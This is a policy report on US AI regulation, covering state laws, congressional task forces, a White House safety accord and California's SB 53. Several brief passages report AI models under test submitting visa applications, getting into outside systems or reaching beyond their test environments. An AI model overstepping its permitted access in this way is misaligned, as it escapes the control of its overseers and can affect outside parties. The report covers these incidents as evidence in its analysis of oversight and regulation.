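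The new act combines many specific rules in 39 sections but has no general duty to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. Companies that run AI companions, chatbots designed to sustain a relationship with the user, must detect signs of suicidal intent and refer the user to help. Large providers of image, audio and video generators must attach data showing where the content came from. An employer announcing mass layoffs must disclose whether the layoffs are related to its use of AI.

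Maroney made concessions on hiring. Employers must tell applicants and staff when software plays a substantial part in an employment decision, but they do not have to assess the software or audit it for bias, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*. The act encourages testing indirectly. An employer cannot defend a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may consider the quality of the employer's anti-bias testing.

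Other states' laws had also weakened O'Keefe's objection about going first. By July 2026, states had enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots that year alone, according to *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026). Both Republican and Democratic states had passed them. Waiting therefore made the bill easier to sign, but much of what the governor eventually signed differed from what the working group's supporters had first proposed.

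### Texas: from precautions to prohibitions

Texas created an AI Advisory Council in 2023 to study the state's own use of the technology. According to MultiState, the council's tasks were to assess whether state government needed a code of ethics for AI and to review agencies' inventories of automated decision systems. In April 2024 the House speaker, Dade Phelan, created a separate select committee to consider private uses of AI as well and recommend legislation. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who had sponsored the council, wrote the main bill that followed.

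Capriglione's first draft resembled Colorado's law. It would have required companies that developed or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out impact assessments. In early 2025 he replaced that draft with House Bill 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June. The final act applies many of the original private-sector duties only to government, though MultiState notes that some transparency duties for private deployers remain.

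For companies, the act mainly prohibits harmful purposes. Nobody may develop or deploy AI to encourage self-harm or crime, infringe constitutional rights or unlawfully discriminate against a protected group. A disparate impact is not enough to prove intent to discriminate, so a rejected applicant could not win merely by showing that a company's software turned down far more members of one group than another. Software can pick up such a bias from old hiring records without anyone intending it. Colorado's original law tried to make companies look for this kind of bias, whereas a Texas company can be safer under this act if nobody meant any harm.

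IAPP's *US state AI legislation* points out that the Texas act still binds more kinds of organisation than many stricter proposals. The act is at level 3 because the state attorney general can penalise violations. The advisory council deserves less credit for the act because its mandate did not cover private companies. Senate Bill 1964, also from 2025, is a better match for the council's work. It orders the state's technology department to establish a code of ethics for government AI, which is a level 2 duty on the subject the council had to study. Legislators had created the council about 24 months earlier.

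House Bill 149 also created a new AI council to advise the legislature. The statute expressly forbids it to issue binding rules.

### Virginia: a bill that one governor could stop

A Virginia law of April 2024 directed an existing body, the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, to analyse how public bodies used AI and report by December 1. The law also dealt with the creation of a separate Commission on Artificial Intelligence. As in Texas, the bill that attracted the most attention concerned business rather than the government use covered by the official study.

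Delegate Michelle Maldonado's High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act would have required companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Deployers would have needed a risk management policy and impact assessments for systems used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. MultiState judged that Virginia's bill came closest to becoming law among about a dozen bills nationwide in 2025 that would have put broad duties on deployers.

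Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed the bill in March 2025. He argued that its framework was too rigid to keep up with the industry and would especially burden small firms without large legal departments. He also thought discrimination and privacy laws already protected people. The bill had passed narrowly, so its supporters had no realistic chance of winning the two-thirds majorities needed to override the veto.

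The veto left the proposed duties on companies at level 0. The commission's assigned analysis was about public bodies, so the veto should not be counted as a complete rejection of its advice. In September 2023, before that analysis began, Youngkin had ordered work on standards for the state's own use of AI. According to Hayden, Virginia also has a law requiring a human to make certain criminal justice decisions instead of leaving them to an AI recommendation. This is a level 2 rule, but its subject alone does not show that it came from the commission.

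Youngkin is a Republican, while Polis and Lamont are Democrats, yet all three objected to broad duties because of the harm to innovation. Their objections had different effects because they acted at different stages. Polis signed his state's bill and sought changes later, Lamont stopped his state's bill before it reached him, and Youngkin vetoed his. None of the advisory bodies could have prevented this, although a study that included the governor's staff might have revealed the disagreement earlier.

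### Washington: advice that arrived alongside new laws

Washington's legislature created its AI Task Force in 2024 to assess uses of AI, develop guiding principles and recommend rules for generative AI. The attorney general's office runs it. Its mandate clearly allowed it to examine private companies, unlike the mandates of the bodies in Texas and Virginia.

The task force's interim report of December 2025 made eight recommendations. Several would put duties on companies. They call for developers to disclose more about their training data, companies to manage the risks of high-risk systems, and health insurers to leave decisions to deny care on medical grounds to qualified clinicians. Others concern government, such as a proposal that police publicly disclose which AI tools they use. The founding law set the final report's deadline for July 2026, after that year's regular session, so any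 bill based on new advice in that report would normally have to wait until 2027.

Washington enacted several AI laws in 2026. One restricts how health insurers use AI, which closely matches the interim recommendation. The timing fits too, but Washington's legislators could easily have found the idea elsewhere. Brennen counts at least six new state laws on this subject in the first half of 2026, and Nebraska, Maryland and Texas passed similar ones in 2025.

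The evidence of the task force's influence is weaker for Washington's new law on companion chatbots. The law requires operators to remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that they are talking to software. It also restricts manipulative techniques that keep minors talking. Most of the year's chatbot laws built on earlier ones in California and New York, Brennen found, so legislators hardly needed a task force to put the subject on the agenda. Another 2026 law requires data showing the origin of AI-generated content. Together these laws put Washington at level 3, but only the insurance law has a reasonably clear counterpart among the task force's specific recommendations for companies.

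### How the five outcomes compare

Time to law again runs from the creation of the advisory body or, in Virginia, where the commission already existed, from the 2024 assignment.

| State | What the body studied | Closest resulting law | Level | Time to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Protection of consumers and workers | Senate Bill 189, May 2026 | 3, with duties from January 2027 | About 23 months |
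| Connecticut | Government and private use | Senate Bill 5, May 2026 | 3 for the group's subjects | About 36 months |
| Texas | Government use | Senate Bill 1964, June 2025 | 2 | About 24 months |
| Virginia | Use by public bodies | None clearly traceable; bill on companies vetoed | 0 for the vetoed bill | None |
| Washington | Uses of AI and rules for generative AI | Health insurance law, 2026 | 3, if the task force deserves credit | About 24 months |

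Unlike the other states' figures, Colorado's 23 months measure the time from the task force to a weaker version of an existing law. In Connecticut, the working group's advice entered a bill within weeks, and nearly all the remaining time went into changing the bill to a version the governor would accept.

### Connecticut's clause on frontier developers

Most of these laws concern discrimination, disclosure or government use, the subjects the study bodies had to examine. State legislatures in general rarely took up frontier models. Of the 2025 bills in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 Supplemental* (2025), 2.9% concerned frontier models and 7.5% proposed task forces.

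The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is the exception among the five states. Under the act, a frontier developer may not punish an employee responsible for managing serious risks for reporting an activity that the employee reasonably believes poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act uses the same computing threshold as California's SB 53 and the same revenue test for large developers. It defines a catastrophic risk as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

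Large frontier developers must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 1, 2027. They must update the employee who reported about the investigation and share reports with directors at least quarterly, except with any director accused in the report. The ban on retaliation has applied since October 2026.

These are enforceable safety duties on frontier developers, so the clause barely reaches level 4. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a thousandth of SB 53's maximum. The attorney general's power to seek a court order is a more serious threat to a large developer. A developer could still comply fully without testing a model, publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident to the state. A list of states with frontier AI laws can reasonably leave out Connecticut if it is limited to laws that require developers to manage the risks themselves.

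The clause's language comes from the California and New York laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The clause therefore does not raise the 2023 working group's outcome above level 3.

The act creates another working group that must propose legislation on the use of general-purpose models and evaluate other states' laws creating independent verification organisations, outside bodies that a state certifies to check AI for safety risks. Its report is due by February 1, 2027, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026). That leaves legislators about four months to act on the report before the regular session ends.

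## Task forces in Congress and the White House

Four senators published an AI policy roadmap in May 2024, and a House task force published a report of more than 250 pages that December. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a law on frontier models. The White House set up its own task force in 2026. Six companies signed safety promises with the President, but companies face no penalty for breaking them.

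### The Senate roadmap

Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, formed the Senate working group in 2023 with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine private forums that autumn, where more than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners briefed senators. The group published the resulting document, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, on May 15, 2024.

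The roadmap's recommendations are unnumbered, and most are bullet points addressed to the Senate's committees. The best-known one is that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence, a target the senators took from NSCAI.

On frontier risk, they asked the committees to work out when the government should require tests before a developer releases a model. They also asked them to investigate the effects of releasing models openly and to consider rules based on what a model can do. For artificial general intelligence, the committees were to define it, estimate how likely and how dangerous it was, and develop a policy.

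The working group raised the right questions in its roadmap but left them unanswered, even though it had spent months with the experts best placed to help answer them. It also did not draft a bill on frontier models. Senators who wanted mandatory testing and senators who wanted to wait could both cite the roadmap in support.

### The House task force

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, appointed 12 members from each party to a House task force on AI. Its chairs were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. The task force's report, published on December 17, 2024, contained 66 findings and 89 recommendations on 15 subjects, from data privacy to farming.

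None of the report's 15 chapters was about frontier models or catastrophic risk. The closest was a chapter on open and closed models, in which the members found little evidence at the time for restricting open models. They advised Congress to evaluate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to keep monitoring the risks. The members had agreed to proceed in small steps because the technology was changing quickly, and in many of their other recommendations they also asked Congress or an agency to study, monitor or evaluate an issue.

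The report's chapter on pre-empting state law described several ways to do this and their drawbacks, but its only recommendation was to study the rules that already applied to AI in different sectors. Legislators from both parties could agree to that, but it left the hardest dispute in federal AI policy unresolved.

The task force ended with that Congress, 17 days after publishing its report, whereas NSCAI's commissioners had given themselves six months after their final report to promote their proposals.

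### What reached the statute book

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, is the binding rule on companies that most clearly overlaps with these documents. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. The senators had supported considering legislation on such images, and the House task force had wanted victims to have the tools they need.

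Neither group deserves much credit for the act. Senators Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the bill in June 2024, six months before the House report. Cruz had taken up the issue after a Texas teenager's classmate spread fake nude pictures of her. The act binds platforms whether or not they make or use AI, so it fits level 3 only loosely.

| Recommendation | Result | Level |
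|---|---|---|
| Act against intimate deepfakes (Senate and House) | TAKE IT DOWN Act, May 2025 | 3, for online platforms |
| Assess the likelihood and risks of artificial general intelligence (Senate) | FY2026 defence act, section 1535, gives a Pentagon committee a similar task | 2 |
| Spend $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence (Senate) | One Big Beautiful Bill Act, July 2025, includes $150 million for AI work at the Department of Energy | 2, for a very small part |
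| Create a national AI research resource by statute (Senate) | Still in a draft bill in June 2026 | 0 |
| Decide when to require tests before release (Senate) | No statute | 0 |
| Study existing AI rules across sectors before acting on pre-emption (House) | No statute | 0 |

The table covers the closest matches and recommendations on disputed subjects, not all 89 items in the House report. The two entries at level 2 are weak evidence of influence. The $150 million is less than half of 1% of what the senators wanted for a single year, and the Pentagon committee also came from the yearly defence bill.

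Other recommendations got partway to becoming law. In January 2026 the Senate passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people who make or share them, but it had gone no further by August, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### Many sponsors, no agreed bill

Legislators had many bills on frontier AI to choose from by September 2026. That month, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products might threaten human existence. The warnings revived interest in bipartisan bills, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to the leaders of Congress that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and pressed for a vote on a federal programme to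 assess and monitor AI systems.

Both chairs of the old House task force were now sponsoring separate bills. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran wanted developers to build in a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Obernolte had written a comprehensive bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Task force work may have prepared them to sponsor legislation, as it did James Maroney in Connecticut, but a sponsor in Congress must persuade many more colleagues.

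Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill in July to require government testing of the most advanced models, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). The bill would have required developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the minimum fine for failing to comply at $100,000 a day.

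Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Klobuchar were negotiating the bill with the best prospects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft from the Senate talks would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. That would easily have reached level 4. But the negotiators disagreed about how far to go, as *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 11. By the end of the month the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that his committee could not take up a bill before the November election.

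Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so neither party could pass one alone. Democrats generally wanted stricter rules, but Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found wide disagreement within both parties. Johnson had signalled that the House would not act before its six-week recess. Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", which gave Republicans little reason to work on a bill he might veto.

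### The objection of September 29

Warner tried to get around the deadlock on September 29 by asking the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a new bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The request fails if any senator objects, and Cruz objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, confirmed this with Warner's office. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) gives the fullest account.

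The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards. Frontier developers would have had to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. They would also have had to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible", but it required incident reporting, which his July bill had made voluntary.

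Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety but objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard that dealt with state laws, and he warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, asked whether companies approaching enormous share offerings would really restrain themselves voluntarily.

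The objection is weak evidence of the Senate's views on Warner's bill. No roll call took place, so nobody knows how many senators would have supported it. Warner could hardly have expected all 100 to agree, because the bill did not yet have a number and senators rarely create a new regulator without a committee vote or a debate.

Party alone does not explain the objection. Two weeks earlier, Republican John Kennedy had failed to get unanimous consent for his own "kill switch" bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The day after stopping Warner, Cruz stopped a bill by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn, that would have let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

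### The dispute over pre-emption

Most Republicans who would accept a federal law on frontier AI want it to replace state laws, so that developers have one set of rules. Many Democrats will not give up state laws without strong federal duties in return. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Sen. Warner's office recalled that defeat in March 2026, when the White House again proposed pre-empting state laws. Trump had meanwhile issued an executive order against state AI laws, and Sen. Schatz introduced a bill to repeal it, according to his office.

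Obernolte and Trahan sought a compromise with their June 2026 draft, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The text of the draft, *The Great American AI Act* (2026) from Rep. Obernolte's office, opens with frontier governance. It defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk partly by a model's anticipated benefits, which might let a developer argue that a very useful model justifies more risk.

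Both sides have a reasonable fear. A developer that faces different duties in California, New York and Illinois will spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on testing. But those states already have enforceable frontier laws, while Congress has only drafts. A weak federal act that overrode the state laws would still count as level 4, yet it would protect the public less than those laws do. How the federal duties compared with the states' would matter more than whether a federal statute existed.

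In October, a House Democrat released a draft to make it easier to sue AI developers, and the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee published a plan on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, written after the Democrats' gains in November, Smith (2026) thinks a federal standard is possible, though state laws would still differ.

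### The White House task force

The administration's first response to frontier risk in 2026 was a voluntary review. Under an executive order reported in June, developers could give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities. The order set a 30-day review window but gave the agencies no power to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

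In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained that the administration had handled new Anthropic and OpenAI models unpredictably and that its standards were opaque (Sen. Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Informal oversight can trouble companies too, because a developer with no duty to wait for approval may still feel pressure to wait, without knowing which tests its model has to pass.

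The task force came next, with Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had appointed in 2025 to senior posts at the Pentagon, the federal personnel office and the FTC, respectively. The administration calls it the Super Intelligence Force because Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

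At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force adopted a charter that started the 120-day period for its answers, which are due around mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to evaluate risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models.

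The leaders of the White House task force run or have run agencies with real powers, unlike the members of the congressional groups. The task force took its first action before it had a charter. A State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The task force responded with a directive that told AI companies to report such incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The directive also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026), but no federal frontier AI statute backs up that warning.

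### What the six companies promised

Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, though Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch that day.

The two-page accord sets out four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

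- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

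The accord had no dates until December 3, when the task force met the six companies. The White House then published deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
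| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for independent board members to have met and checked that the company is keeping its promises |

The accord is not legally binding and carries no penalty. Its outcome is level 1. The commitments also give the companies a lot of leeway. The companies must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The minimum standards are internal, and a company only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

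The accord's design resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and a board committee. Clayton knows that system from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. But the accord lacks the legal enforcement behind financial audits. American law requires those audits, a public board inspects the auditors of listed companies, and executives who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison.

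### For and against voluntary promises

Asked on September 29 why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also called the accord morally binding. Johnson praised the industry's plans for internal and external review and has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation". Administration officials and Cruz have often argued that heavy regulation would help China.

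Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, gave a more practical argument for starting this way. He suggested that the government first find out which rules companies think they can operate within, possibly leading to some form of certification. The parties can negotiate an accord in weeks and revise it easily, whereas Congress might take years to correct a badly drafted statute. The signatories accepted that turning their commitments into law might eventually make sense. California followed this order when SB 53 required developers to keep safety plans that many already published voluntarily.

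Critics mainly object that the companies have strong reasons to break or weaken their promises when safety gets expensive. Schatz was thinking of share offerings, but a rival's new model could create the same pressure. A voluntary accord also does not bind a developer that does not sign it. Hawley, a Republican, wants mandatory testing before release for national security reasons. Some industry leaders were asking for regulation in September, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), which weakens the claim that only outsiders want binding rules.

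Recent incidents support arguments both for and against relying on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases in which models under test got into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments. The companies reported these cases themselves, which suggests that voluntary disclosure can work. But four of the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had already promised President Biden in July 2023 that they would test models internally and externally before release. That promise carried no penalty either, and the incidents still happened.

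The December dates improve on the 2023 commitments because by January 1 anyone can ask each company whether it has hired an auditor. A company that has not will have to explain why to an administration that buys its products. This puts real pressure on companies, but only if officials care whether they have hired auditors.

### Could existing law enforce the accord?

Existing law could punish some broken promises, mostly through rules against deception. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A company may therefore break the law by falsely telling customers that it is keeping a promise, even if it was free not to make that promise.

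Privacy Shield, an arrangement for sending personal data from the EU to the United States, is a good precedent for enforcing voluntary commitments. American companies chose whether to join, but the FTC took action against those that falsely claimed to take part or comply. The accord would be harder to enforce because its commitments are vaguer and the companies made them to the government, not to customers.

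If a signatory falsely announces that it has hired an outside auditor, the FTC would have a plausible deception case if the claim mattered to customers. A company that hires an auditor and then ignores the findings would face less legal risk, unless it had told the public that it fixed every problem. A company that openly withdraws from the accord has probably deceived nobody, even if its models become more dangerous as a result.

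The penalties would also come slowly. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually obtains an order against the company first and can then seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook accepted such an order on privacy in 2012 and agreed seven years later, in 2019, to pay $5 billion for violating it.

Enforcement would also depend on the priorities of the agency's leaders. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that chatbots designed to avoid discriminatory outputs might break the same law, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). An agency can use a broad ban on deception to enforce safety promises or to discourage companies from following a state's AI law.

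State attorneys general have their own consumer protection laws, and many can seek fines for a first violation. Investors could also apply pressure. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are publicly traded, so a false claim about safety controls could break securities law if it mattered to investors. Both kinds of law only require a company to be truthful about what it is doing, not to make its models safe.

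SB 53, a California law, comes closest to making the accord enforceable. It forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it. If a signatory included the accord's outside audits in that framework and then failed to have them done, California's Attorney General could seek a penalty. The company could avoid this by leaving the audits out of its framework, and Congress could end this means of enforcement by overriding the state law.

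## California, 2024 to 2025: a veto, an expert report and SB 53

California's SB 53, which could make parts of the White House accord enforceable, followed the veto of a stricter bill. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 and asked three academics how the state should regulate frontier models. They published their report in June 2025, and Wiener put much of it into SB 53, which Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The outcome is level 4, a level that no advisory body's own advice reached in the earlier cases.

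### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, set up cybersecurity protections and be able to shut the model down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable critical harm, and take reasonable precautions. The bill would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis *SB 53* (July 2025).

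An outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have set the auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer planned to train a covered model.

A developer that broke the rules could have faced penalties if its model killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first offence was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later offences. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also have sought damages or a court order.

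### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom had three main objections. He thought a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading.

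In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Of his first two objections, one suggests covering more models, but the other suggests exempting large models that do harmless work. A bill that identifies dangerous models by their size can't satisfy either. The third objection was easier to meet, since experts could gather the evidence in a few months.

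### The working group

Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They drew on scholars from their own institutions, who took part in a personal capacity. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists 23 contributors. Companies had no seats, unlike in the EU's expert group, but they could comment on a draft.

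The group reviewed published research, company documents and the International AI Safety Report, a survey by 96 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It ran no experiments. It also studied how governments had handled earlier technologies, and concluded from the history of the internet that early design choices are hard to undo, and from tobacco that companies may hide what they know about a product's dangers.

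The oil industry case bears most directly on outside checks. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that the science was uncertain. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent risk assessment could have given policymakers this evidence earlier. Some commenters on the draft thought the comparison was unfair because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. In the final version, the group says it does not mean to attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers.

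Bommasani and colleagues also took a broad view of what counts as evidence, accepting predictions, simulations and tests designed to make a model misbehave. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause enormous harm. A cautious panel could have read Newsom's request for policy based on "empirical evidence and science" as a reason to wait until a model hurt someone. The group's broader reading removed the main argument for postponing a law until after an accident.

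The draft came out on March 18, 2025, with an online form for comments. More than 60 comments arrived, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Commenters disagreed about whether computing power was a useful way to decide which models to regulate. Several pointed out that few organisations were qualified to evaluate frontier models and that there were no agreed standards for doing so. Others doubted that the state had the expertise to regulate AI.

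In response, the group strengthened its warning against relying only on computing power and put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of reportable incidents. It also added newer evidence of risk. In April 2025 OpenAI had reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May Anthropic had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Neither finding existed when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so the delay did produce better evidence. But the companies published that evidence voluntarily, and no state law would have required them to.

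### What the group recommended

The final report of June 17, 2025, sets out eight principles and does not argue for or against any particular bill. Most of its practical advice concerns five subjects.

The group wanted developers to disclose more about where they get training data, how they manage safety and security, what tests they run before release and how people use their models. It relied heavily on a 2024 index of 14 developers, on which they averaged 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects on society. Rishi Bommasani, one of the report's two lead writers, was also the index's first author, so the group was partly citing its own members' work.

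The group called third-party evaluation "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand their models' risks and have commercial reasons to play them down. Its most specific proposal for outside evaluation was a safe harbour for independent researchers. Many developers' terms of service prohibit some kinds of safety research, so a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. The report does not specify a yearly audit for every developer, though it cites bills in other states that would require one.

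Whistleblower law has a similar gap. Existing protections mostly cover people who report lawbreaking, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. The group suggested that legislators consider protecting people who report such risks in good faith. It left open whether the protections should cover contractors, noting that this would improve accountability but cost companies more.

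The group proposed an incident reporting system like those for aviation and vaccines. Developers would have to report serious events, and users could report them voluntarily. The list of reportable events should start short, because too many trivial reports could hide the important ones.

The last subject was which developers a law should cover. Computing power is a convenient test because a company can estimate it before training starts, but it predicts risk poorly. Bommasani and colleagues would use it at most as a first filter. They also cautioned against tests based on company size because small firms can build powerful models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They said the state should be able to change both the measure and the threshold, whatever test legislators chose.

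### SB 53, provision by provision

The Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 as a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. On July 8, three weeks after the report, Wiener added requirements for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reporting. SB 1047 would also have required safety plans, so he didn't need the group to suggest those. The incident system is a clearer sign of the group's influence, because it combines compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from the public, as the group had advised.

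The enacted law keeps SB 1047's computing threshold but replaces its training-cost test with a company-revenue test. For example, a company that trains a frontier model but has only $300 million in revenue does not count as a large frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but it does not have to publish a safety framework or the results of its risk assessments.

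The text on AGORA lists ten subjects that a large developer's framework must cover, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from using models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

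The law sets no minimum level of safety for these frameworks. It binds developers to their own promises, so one that promises to withhold any model able to help a novice make a biological weapon has a much stricter legal duty than one that promises only to consider the matter carefully. A developer can also weaken its promise, as long as it publishes its reasons. The law therefore works best on companies that have already made specific commitments and want to keep their reputation for honouring them.

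A large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments each time it releases a new frontier model, and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but where it can do so safely, it must describe what it removed and why. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments for models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The July version of the bill would have required developers to publish these internal assessments.

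All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If someone's life is in imminent danger, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident became much narrower between July and September. The July text included any theft of a model's weights, but the final law includes a theft only if it leads to death, injury or the realisation of a catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report that a foreign spy agency had copied its model if none of these followed.

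The group's advice to start with a short list partly supports this change. But Bommasani and colleagues also praised reporting systems in other fields for catching near misses, and a stolen model that nobody has yet misused is a good example of a near miss.

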